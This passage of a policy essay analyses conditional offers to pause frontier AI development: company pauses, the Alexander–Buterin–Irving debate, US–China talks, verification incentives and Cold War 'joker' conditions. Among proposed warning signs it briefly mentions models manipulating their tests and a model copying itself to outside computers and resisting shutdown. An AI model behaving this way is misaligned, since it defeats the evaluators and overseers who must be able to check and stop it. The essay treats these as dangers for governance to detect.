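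A company that did not want to slow down could use antitrust law as an excuse, by offering to join an agreement that the law prevents its rivals from making. Senators made a comparable demand in 1997, when they asked for commitments that the Berlin Mandate had excluded from the Kyoto talks. Amodei's request for a waiver counts in his favor, because he tried to remove the obstacle rather than just citing it. Altman was also right that companies can do much without a waiver. Antitrust law does not stop a company from deciding on its own to train more slowly, and companies that obey a law requiring all of them to do so are not colluding.

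### Should one company pause first?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks Anthropic's pause is an option the company does not plan to use. CA23 argues in more detail that Anthropic's actions show it is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and that it intends to stop only near the end and spend whatever lead it has on safety research. CA23 accepts, however, that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic's defenders can also point to the six weeks it has already given up.

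The usual defense of continuing is that a lone pause would let less careful developers take the lead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argues that a company can take on extra monitoring and delays only if it is ahead of its competitors and has some market power. If the leaders stopped now, he argues, those behind would catch up and companies would take greater risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsors Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of it. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he would have little reason to want an immediate pause even if every company joined.

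The writer Scott Alexander is more worried about AI and reaches a similar conclusion about pausing alone. His essay *Against SURA*, published in the fall of 2026, criticizes a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness." By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA believe that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue, that worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

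Alexander's argument, in Mowshowitz's summary, compares two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander prefers but considers unlikely. Plan C covers what happens without one. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it in four steps:

1. Safety-minded companies race and widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
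3. They put their full effort into making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

If safety-minded companies stop now and their worried employees leave, nobody will be able to carry out Plan C. Alexander thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on this fallback, so he would not give it up to make a global pause slightly more likely. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which he said that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

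Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts in practice to racing. Its supporters, like nationalists in the industry, think the good side should build dangerous AI first. Buterin argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because almost every company can consider itself the careful one. If each tries to widen its lead for the sake of safety, they end up in the race they all say they want to avoid.

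The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best outcome and that people should prepare in case they don't get one. But he doubts that moderate forms of unilateral stopping would damage the fallback, and thinks they might help it. He also notes that the two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments, since Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause.

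Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one frontier company pause first and resume if others do not follow. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to safety research and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It could then work with others to strengthen the pause. The Senate took a similar approach to the Chemical Weapons Convention, when the United States joined before Russia and kept a threat to withdraw.

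Irving also disputes the assumption that a company will more readily agree to a conditional pause than to an immediate one. To carry out a conditional promise, the company must decide whether its rivals have really stopped and how they will react, often from ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom act on. Irving's own plan does not entirely avoid the problem, because the pausing company must still decide whether anyone has followed. But it stays paused while it decides, whereas a company that has only offered to pause keeps training.

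The disagreement between Alexander and Irving is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company and a careless one both race, and 5 percent if both pause. If the careful company stops for good and its rival does not, the chance rises to 14 percent. If the careful company stops briefly, sees that its rival has not stopped, and resumes, it loses part of its lead and the chance is 10.5 percent.

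A permanent lone pause then reduces the danger only if it has more than a 44 percent chance of getting the rival to pause too. A trial pause needs only about a 9 percent chance. A conditional offer adds no danger if the rival refuses, but a trial pause can still be safer. If the offer has a 10 percent chance of success, for example, it lowers the overall danger to 9.5 percent, and a trial pause lowers it further if its own chance of success is above 18 percent. Whether a company should pause first therefore depends largely on how much more persuasive an actual pause is than a promise.

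The EU's experience gives Irving little support, because its unconditional cut did not visibly move the United States. Training runs may be easier to influence, since a handful of companies would have to respond rather than dozens of parliaments. Lifland similarly thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and resume cautiously if negotiations fail.

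The trial pause adds little danger only if it is short compared with the company's lead. A company three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be in front when it resumes. If its lead is less than a month, as CA23 forecasts for Anthropic, the same pause would put it behind, and the danger could approach the 14 percent for a permanent stop. Anthropic's delayed training run did not test Irving's proposal, because other research continued and Amodei did not make the restart depend on whether OpenAI or Google followed.

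## The United States, China and limits on AI

American officials often cite China as a reason not to limit AI, and they make two arguments that sound alike. One is that the United States should not limit AI unless China does, a reciprocity condition that China could meet by limiting its own AI. The other is that the United States should not accept a limit that would end its lead over China. This objection would remain even if China limited its own AI, because it includes no condition for China to meet.

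An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and is considering a six-month pause.

| | China continues | China pauses |
|---|---|---|
| United States continues | US 6 months ahead | US 12 months ahead |
| United States pauses | Level | US 6 months ahead |

A U.S. government that only wants the largest possible lead will keep developing AI whether or not China pauses. A Chinese pause would give it no reason to stop, because continuing would double its lead. A government that also fears what uncontrolled AI might do would prefer a joint pause to a race, because its lead would be the same either way and the pause would be less dangerous.

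### Bessent, Johnson and Trump

By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in talks with China, rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

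Bessent's remark is close to "not unless China does," but he did not say that the United States would pause if China agreed to. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said the remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American position or that the position would stay the same regardless. Bessent also presented China's refusal as a fact, although the think tank was still urging the administration to ask China whether it was open to slowing down.

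Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said on September 15 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) relayed his comments from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Johnson's first argument could support a joint moratorium, since China would catch up only if the United States stopped alone. But his confidence in self-regulation suggests that he saw little need for a moratorium even if China joined.

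President Trump was clearer, telling reporters on September 26 that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes," according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot." He also rejected cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is the second argument, and a Chinese offer to slow down would not address it. Trump also compared warnings about AI to other supposed hoaxes, including climate change. If he believes that the danger is invented, he would see no benefit in a joint limit to offset its disadvantages.

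Bessent moved toward the same argument in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, a Chinese promise to slow down could not replace the American lead.

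The size of the American lead matters to both arguments, and it looks different for chips than for models. Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in developing its own chips and the technology around them. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. Both can be true, because Chinese companies may get good results from worse chips or from chips they buy abroad. But an official who says that the United States is far ahead has trouble arguing that even a short pause would lose the lead. If the lead is small, a pause would be riskier, but the lead would also offer less protection.

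### The Coons–Cotton resolution

A year earlier, senators had put the second argument into a resolution on American "dominance" in AI. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on November 6, 2025, and two more senators from each party cosponsored it (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). Like the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, it stated an opinion and would have no legal force.

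The U.S. Senate's *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage* calls American primacy in AI a "national imperative." Its eight numbered paragraphs support controls on chip exports to China, priority for American companies in buying advanced chips, exports of American AI to allies, and investment in energy. Its sponsors wanted American companies to build the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of models in the United States.

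None of the eight paragraphs proposes a limit on American AI or describes anything China could do to obtain one. The fourth calls China's efforts to close the gap and leap ahead "a clear and imminent threat to the United States." Under this wording, a Chinese company that developed AI slowly and carefully would still be a threat if it caught up, so the sponsors would be satisfied only if China stayed behind.

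The resolution also states that American companies produced 43 to 120 times as much computing power as their Chinese equivalents, counting both the number and the quality of their chips. These figures suggest that the United States had some room to slow down, but the sponsors concluded that the country should protect its advantage.

A reciprocal limit could partly address Coons's stated fears that China would strengthen its weapons and launch more cyberattacks on American industry. A senator with those fears might support an agreement that stopped both countries from building AI systems that could be used in these ways, if inspectors could verify compliance. The resolution came about ten months before the calls for a slowdown, so its sponsors were not rejecting a specific proposal.

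### China's calls for control and its conditions

Chinese leaders speak more favorably about international rules for AI. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, President Xi Jinping said countries should take AI's risks seriously and ensure that it is "always under human control." After Trump rejected cooperation in September, the Chinese foreign ministry said all parties could strengthen exchanges and seek consensus.

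Xi did not offer to slow down. His government sees controlling AI and developing it quickly as compatible aims. In the same speech he promoted openness, which many people took as support for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer cannot withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Some experts thought Xi's remarks on safety might signal future restrictions on these models, but he did not announce any.

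Chinese commentators also saw the American slowdown proposals as an attempt to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert whom Qi interviewed, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the safety argument a way for the companies to protect their own interests. When asked about the slowdown debate on September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper efforts to govern AI.

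They had some reason to be suspicious. In his September essay calling for pacing, Amodei also urged the United States to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. To Beijing, a proposal that everyone slow down while China loses access to chips can easily look like a plan to preserve the American lead. But Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was too sweeping, because Anthropic delayed a training run two months later.

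Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as a list of China's terms for the coming talks. It set out two principles, which the Center for American Progress quotes from a translation. First, the two countries had to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition." Second, the United States had to prove that any rules worked equally well against its own companies. According to the post, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models and disclose their risks.

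The second principle is a reciprocity condition that requires the United States to go first. The think tank considered it mostly met. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment is too generous to Washington, because the federal government was keeping its testing rules secret and the audits were more than a year away. Still, the United States could meet most of the condition by publishing those rules and bringing the audits forward, and neither step would require it to slow down.

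The demand to separate security from competition is harder to meet. American officials defend chip controls as a security measure, while China sees them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers also use "loss of control" to mean many different things. Either government could therefore avoid an agreement by disputing what counts as a threat. A narrow list of dangers, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists being shut down, would make that harder.

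The Center for American Progress thinks China has a selfish reason to want such an agreement. The Communist Party's main concern is staying in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank says the party probably worries less about Chinese companies, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. This guess is plausible, but Chinese leaders have not confirmed it.

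### The September summit and the incident channel

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent called the talks on trade and AI successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as "candid, in-depth and constructive." Before the meeting, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

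Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House on September 24 he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted new curbs. Some American lawmakers and experts had hoped for a breakthrough on AI, but Trump told reporters, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it."

Late on September 25 the White House announced two modest results: the governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the same account. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows that China publicly welcomed the dialogue.

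The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said its next exchange would take place "by November," while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November." "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks concern only AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but China's announcement did not use it.

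Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

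A channel for reporting AI incidents could make limits on AI easier to negotiate, though it would not impose any. A government that promptly reports its own accidents gives the other some evidence of what is happening in its laboratories. Reporting also gives the rival material for criticism, so each government may wait for the other to report first. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research center at Georgetown University, thinks the United States could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it has observed and what it is doing in response. The Center for American Progress suggested beginning with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

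The think tank had proposed five results for the September talks. The governments agreed to one, the channel, and partly to another, regular meetings. The announcements did not cover the think tank's central aim, a discussion of how to pace AI development. The think tank had also wanted both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. This proposal needs less reciprocity than a pause. If only American companies published their methods, Chinese developers could use them to make their own models safer, which would benefit Americans too.

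### The accord with companies

On September 29, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign what he called a "morally binding" agreement on AI safety. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It refers only vaguely to possible future laws or regulations.

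The White House accord did not depend on China or call for the companies to slow down. Basu summarized its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start." David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Within days of the summit, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This seems to contradict the dialogue he had just approved. He may have meant that he would exchange warnings with China but not share technology, since he had said he would rather not "integrate." Two countries can limit AI without sharing models or doing joint research, but they would have to let each other inspect some of what they do, and Trump's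 objection to opening up would still apply to those inspections.

His administration had already restricted American models without waiting for China. Earlier in 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. It also exempted Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework, so American companies were treated more strictly in their own country than their Chinese competitors were. These measures delayed releases but did not stop the companies from developing new models. They still weaken the claim that the United States can't accept any limit before China does, because officials evidently thought some precautions were worth taking alone.

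### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent described a fuller agenda for the dialogue on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed these subjects, so it is unclear how much of his agenda China had accepted.

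By November 17 the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi met two days later at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the governments may count it as the promised November exchange. It is unclear whether their officials also met separately.

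The leaders did reach one agreement about the use of AI. Bessent said it was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new agreement is a reciprocal limit, but the two leaders probably gave up little by accepting it, since neither had much reason to hand control of major operations to a machine. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition," and he did not describe any way to verify it.

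Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under license. But Bessent said China was ordering few as it tried to develop its own chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

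### Would China cheat?

A common objection to an agreement is that China would sign it and continue in secret. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats this as a problem for both countries. The United States could lose a strategic advantage if it paused and China did not, and China would have every reason to break the agreement if it paused but suspected that American companies were secretly continuing. Each country therefore needs enough confidence that the other is also restrained.

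Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who previously ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, does not think this requires trust. The countries disagree about censorship, privacy and military power, but neither benefits from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. She would therefore have them agree in advance on warning signs:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help
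- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development methods that make it much harder for humans to see what AI systems are doing

When these signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development before reaching the danger. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit. It also partly meets China's demand to separate security from competition, because ordinary commercial progress would not trigger the restrictions. But by September some companies already thought that AI was speeding up their own research, so the governments might have to apply the first test immediately and would then disagree about the threshold.

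Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. An agreement only needs a high enough chance of detection, and a large enough penalty, to make compliance the better choice. Let *G* be what a country gains by cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if caught, and *q* the chance of being caught. Cheating is the worse choice if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*. If the gain is 10 and the chance of detection is 40 percent, the loss must exceed 15. At 80 percent, it only needs to exceed 2.5. Better inspections therefore greatly reduce the punishment an agreement needs, which matters because it is hard to punish a country as powerful as China or the United States.

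The country in the lead can also tolerate slower detection of cheating than the follower can. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries pause, and a secret Chinese program takes three months to discover. The United States can then resume with a three-month lead. If the United States cheats for three months instead, China falls from six months behind to nine. American officials who believe they have a large lead therefore have less reason to fear Chinese cheating than China has to fear American cheating. The lead gives less protection if AI accelerates research, since a secret program could then achieve much more in three months.

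### A fair deal and a threat

Verification would not help if China didn't want the agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Although a joint pause would apply equally to both countries, the United States could keep its lead without having to defend it, while China would give up its chance to catch up.

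Goldstein and Peter Salib propose that the United States threaten China with "throttling," or holding back its AI development, to encourage a pacing deal that would slow both countries. U.S. controls on advanced chips are the most obvious means of throttling.

A threat and a fair deal are both useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that continuing the race is worth 3 to China, and a pause that freezes it in second place is worth 2. China refuses the pause. If the United States can credibly threaten to reduce the value of racing to 1, China accepts. But it will want to leave as soon as it can make enough of its own chips, because racing would then be worth 3 again. A fairer deal, perhaps one that let China narrow the gap or share more of the benefits of AI, might be worth 4, which would give China a reason to stay after the threat had weakened.

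The threat works only if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. If the United States restricts chips whatever China does, the controls give China no reason to slow down. The November restrictions appear to have this weakness. In his public comments, Bessent did not suggest that the United States would ease them in return for Chinese restraint. The controls also become less effective as China develops its own chips, which is one reason to offer a deal soon.

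A fairer deal would be hard for many American politicians to accept. The sponsors of the Coons–Cotton resolution described China's attempt to close the gap as a threat in itself, and Trump wants to keep the lead large. If Goldstein and Salib are right, China will refuse any deal that requires the United States to stay permanently in first place, so "the Chinese won't pause" could be true because of the terms the United States demands.

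### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, would have the United States pause before reaching a deal and resume if the talks fail. This resembles Irving's proposal for a single company, but a national pause would stop all the American companies at once, so none would fall behind another.

An American pause would also largely meet the second Chinese condition, that rules work against American companies first. It would answer Ma's accusation that Americans want others to slow down while they keep running. It would also test Bessent's claim about China, since Chinese leaders would have to respond to an actual pause.

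As with a company's trial pause, how much a pause would set the United States back depends on how long it lasts compared with the lead. Arms and climate negotiations have usually taken years, so the government would need to set a deadline early and be willing to keep it. China would have an incentive to prolong the talks, because it could use the time to catch up. Washington could reduce this incentive by keeping its chip controls in place during the pause and offering to ease them only as part of a final agreement. China might then see the pause as less generous, but it would have more reason to reach a deal quickly.

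Many people would still find this too risky. A government that sees little danger in AI would give up part of its lead for nothing, and neither Trump nor Johnson is likely to try it. The plan makes sense for a government that takes the danger seriously and thinks a real pause would persuade China more than another offer to talk.

### A coalition of two

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China and add other countries later. The two countries have most of the world's leading AI companies, so an agreement between them would cover most of the immediate danger, and no other government could keep it from taking effect by refusing to join.

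The draft is much stricter than Wagman's brakes. It would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Smaller training runs would be allowed, but those above a lower threshold would be monitored. To check compliance, governments would track AI chips and keep all but small groups of them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

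Modern training runs need many specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes a large data center hard to hide and a limit on computing power easier to verify. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computing power at the start. Scher and his colleagues would therefore also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. That ban would be harder to verify, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm without a visible facility.

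The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. A year later, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had proposed a limit on how capable its models could become.

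## Telling a blocking condition from a real offer

Outsiders cannot see whether Bessent would support a pause if China agreed to one, or whether Anthropic would stop if its rivals did. They can only examine the terms that each party sets and how it behaves. Six questions help:

1. Could the other party meet the condition in time?
2. Is it precise enough for everyone to see when somebody has met it?
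3. Who judges?
4. What did its author do to get it met?
5. What did its author do meanwhile?
6. Did its author act when somebody met it, or nearly did?

A condition that nobody can meet blocks agreement even if the proposer is sincere. The proposer's conduct is better evidence than the condition itself of whether they want an agreement.

| Case | Could others meet it in time? | Was it precise? | Who judged? | Effort to get it met | Author's conduct meanwhile | Action when met or nearly met |
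|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd–Hagel Resolution | Not at Kyoto, possibly later | Partly | The president, then the Senate | Byrd urged more talks; Hagel tried to stop spending on them | Passed no limit on carbon dioxide | Unknown, as no treaty came to a vote |
| Developing countries' "you first" | Not by 1997 | No | Each developing country | Pressed rich countries to cut; refused New Zealand's guarantee | Kept only their general duties, though two offered limits | Never clearly met, but the largest made pledges from 2009 |
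| Chemical weapons: waiting for Russia and hostile states | Not before the treaty took effect | Mostly | The president | Little | The US went on destroying its stockpile | Not met, but the Senate approved the treaty |
| Kigali: ending China's special status | Not before the vote | Yes | The protocol's members | Told the secretary of state to propose it | Cut HFCs under a 2020 law | Not met, but the US joined |
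| EU offer of 30 percent | Possibly | No | The EU | Negotiated and set an example | Put a 20 percent cut into law | Disputed; the EU never adopted the higher target |
| AI companies, mainly Anthropic | Perhaps, with government help | No | Each company | Admitted evaluators and asked for a law | Made short delays but continued research | Not yet tested |
| US government on AI | Unclear, as it has set no terms | No | The president | Agreed to talks and an incident channel | Delayed some American models; tightened chip controls | Not yet tested |

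### The doubtful entries

The Byrd–Hagel row has two answers about effort because the sponsors behaved differently. Byrd's conduct looks more like a real offer, although he voted against a mild limit on American emissions in 2003. Argentina's promise was the closest thing to a test of the Senate as a whole, but Clinton never gave senators a treaty to vote on.

Developing countries wanted to see results from rich countries, which would have taken about a decade, before they discussed limits. That was understandable after rich countries had missed their 1992 aim, but the developing countries' refusal of New Zealand's guarantee is evidence against their sincerity. China and India announced targets in 2009 even though the United States had never made its Kyoto cut. Their costs and interests had changed by then, so this doesn't prove that they were bluffing in 1997.

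For chemical weapons, the table attributes the condition to the 34 senators who voted to wait for Russia. At least eight of them then voted to join without Russia, so for them waiting was more a preference than a condition. The Kigali Amendment barely qualifies for the table, because American membership never depended on China's status.

The conditions in the EU's offer were vague, and the EU kept the right to decide whether anyone had met them. But a precise condition can be a poor measure of what matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the conditions on which governments might later relax a limit on AI, and finds that the more accurate conditions are usually harder to verify. Anyone can check whether a fixed date has passed, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Governments care more about whether the risk is acceptable, but they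 could argue about that indefinitely.

The same trade-off applies to conditions for accepting a limit. Byrd hoped that people would recognize a country's best effort when they saw it. That standard allowed for differences between Mexico and Gambia, but a ceiling in tons would have been easier to check. Letting somebody else judge can ease this problem. Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period, after which an organization set up at the start would specify when development could safely continue. In every row except Kigali, whoever wrote the condition kept the judgment for themselves or their own government.

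### The AI entries

The row for AI companies combines very different behavior. The employees' letter of July 2026 conceded that no company or country would slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a former Microsoft executive's reply: "It is their company. They could just stop." According to Fortune (2026), the usual answer is that a company slowing down alone would fall behind its competitors, so the companies wanted government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once.

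The executive was right that a company can stop when it wants to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But OpenAI was dealing with a security breach, and a brief emergency stop is much easier for a company to bear than a long slowdown. In a cautious statement on the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said it believed that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, but it did not say what would make it slow down.

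Companies could also try to meet the condition among themselves. In a September letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to establish an agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Antitrust law gave the companies a real reason to hesitate. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law. Legislation is slower, but it would also bind companies that don't want to slow down.

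The US government is the hardest to classify, because Bessent's remarks implied a condition and Trump's did not. Bessent said in November that he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says*, 2026), but he was talking about trade, testing methods and warnings of accidents. Neither man has said what China would have to do for the United States to accept a limit on its most capable models. Until one of them does, the government's position is closer to a refusal than to a conditional offer.

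### The "joker" in disarmament proposals

Scholars of the Cold War described blocking conditions long before the climate talks. Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, argued that every American and Soviet plan since 1945 had combined popular proposals with at least one feature, which he called the "joker," that the other side could not accept. The other side had to reject the plan, and the proposer could then accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. The idea also appears in Spanier and Nogee's *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), subtitled "A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship."

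After the Second World War, for example, the Soviet Union called for an immediate ban on atomic weapons without workable inspections. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have had to give it up without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building one. The American alternative, the Baruch Plan, would have put atomic energy under international control, but it required the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violators. Nogee thought this requirement unnecessary, since the Western powers could have acted against a violator in self-defense without the Council's approval.

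A government could also replace one joker with another. For years the Soviet Union demanded that the major powers cut their armies by a third, which would have preserved its numerical advantage. In May 1955 it accepted almost the same troop ceilings the West had proposed, but only if countries closed their military bases abroad, which Nogee saw as a demand to dissolve NATO. The following year the United States rejected the ceilings it had once favored. The two sides could therefore move closer on individual points for a decade without approaching an agreement.

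The Byrd–Hagel Resolution's demand for developing-country commitments resembles a blocking condition because it was popular with voters and conflicted with the Berlin Mandate. But unlike the demand about the veto, it addressed a real problem, since emissions were growing fastest in the countries that Kyoto exempted. The resolution's test of serious economic harm could more easily have served as a backup blocking condition, since opponents could have invoked it even if China had accepted limits.

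Nogee's account also shows why restraint in the meantime needs careful interpretation. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after it had finished a series of tests and just before an American series was due to begin. An AI company that announced a pause between two training runs would give up similarly little.

A party gives stronger evidence that it wants an agreement when it drops a blocking condition. In 1957 the United States refused to stop nuclear tests unless countries also stopped producing nuclear material for weapons. It officially gave up this demand early in 1959 and asked only for effective inspection. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain still could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so in 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground.

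### Why a refusal does not prove bad faith

Nogee acknowledged that some jokers may have been bargaining points or the result of unresolved disputes within a government. The side making a proposal may also insist on terms the other side dislikes because the agreement would not work without them. A ban on atomic weapons, for example, needed inspections even though the Soviets objected to them.

A refusal is only weak evidence that a reciprocity condition was insincere, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all such conditions are sincere, and that other parties refuse 60 percent of the sincere ones and 95 percent of the insincere ones. After a refusal, the chance that a condition was sincere falls only from 50 to 39 percent. Now suppose that 10 percent of sincere proposers and 60 percent of insincere ones would try to stop their own diplomats from seeking acceptance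 of the condition. If a proposer does this and the condition is also refused, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

One famous proposal that was seen as a blocking condition later became a treaty. On November 18, 1981, President Reagan proposed the "zero option" for medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union would remove the missiles it had deployed, and the United States would not deploy the ones it was planning. A participant, in recollections published by ADST (2016), an American oral history association, said that people saw the proposal as an attempt to sabotage the talks because they believed the Soviets would never accept anything close to it.

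Thomas Graham, an arms control official under Reagan, told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the administration had wanted the negotiations to fail so that it could deploy its missiles. Other officials he interviewed denied this. Richard Perle, who had devised the zero option, recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was hard to persuade because he "was afraid the Soviets would accept it."

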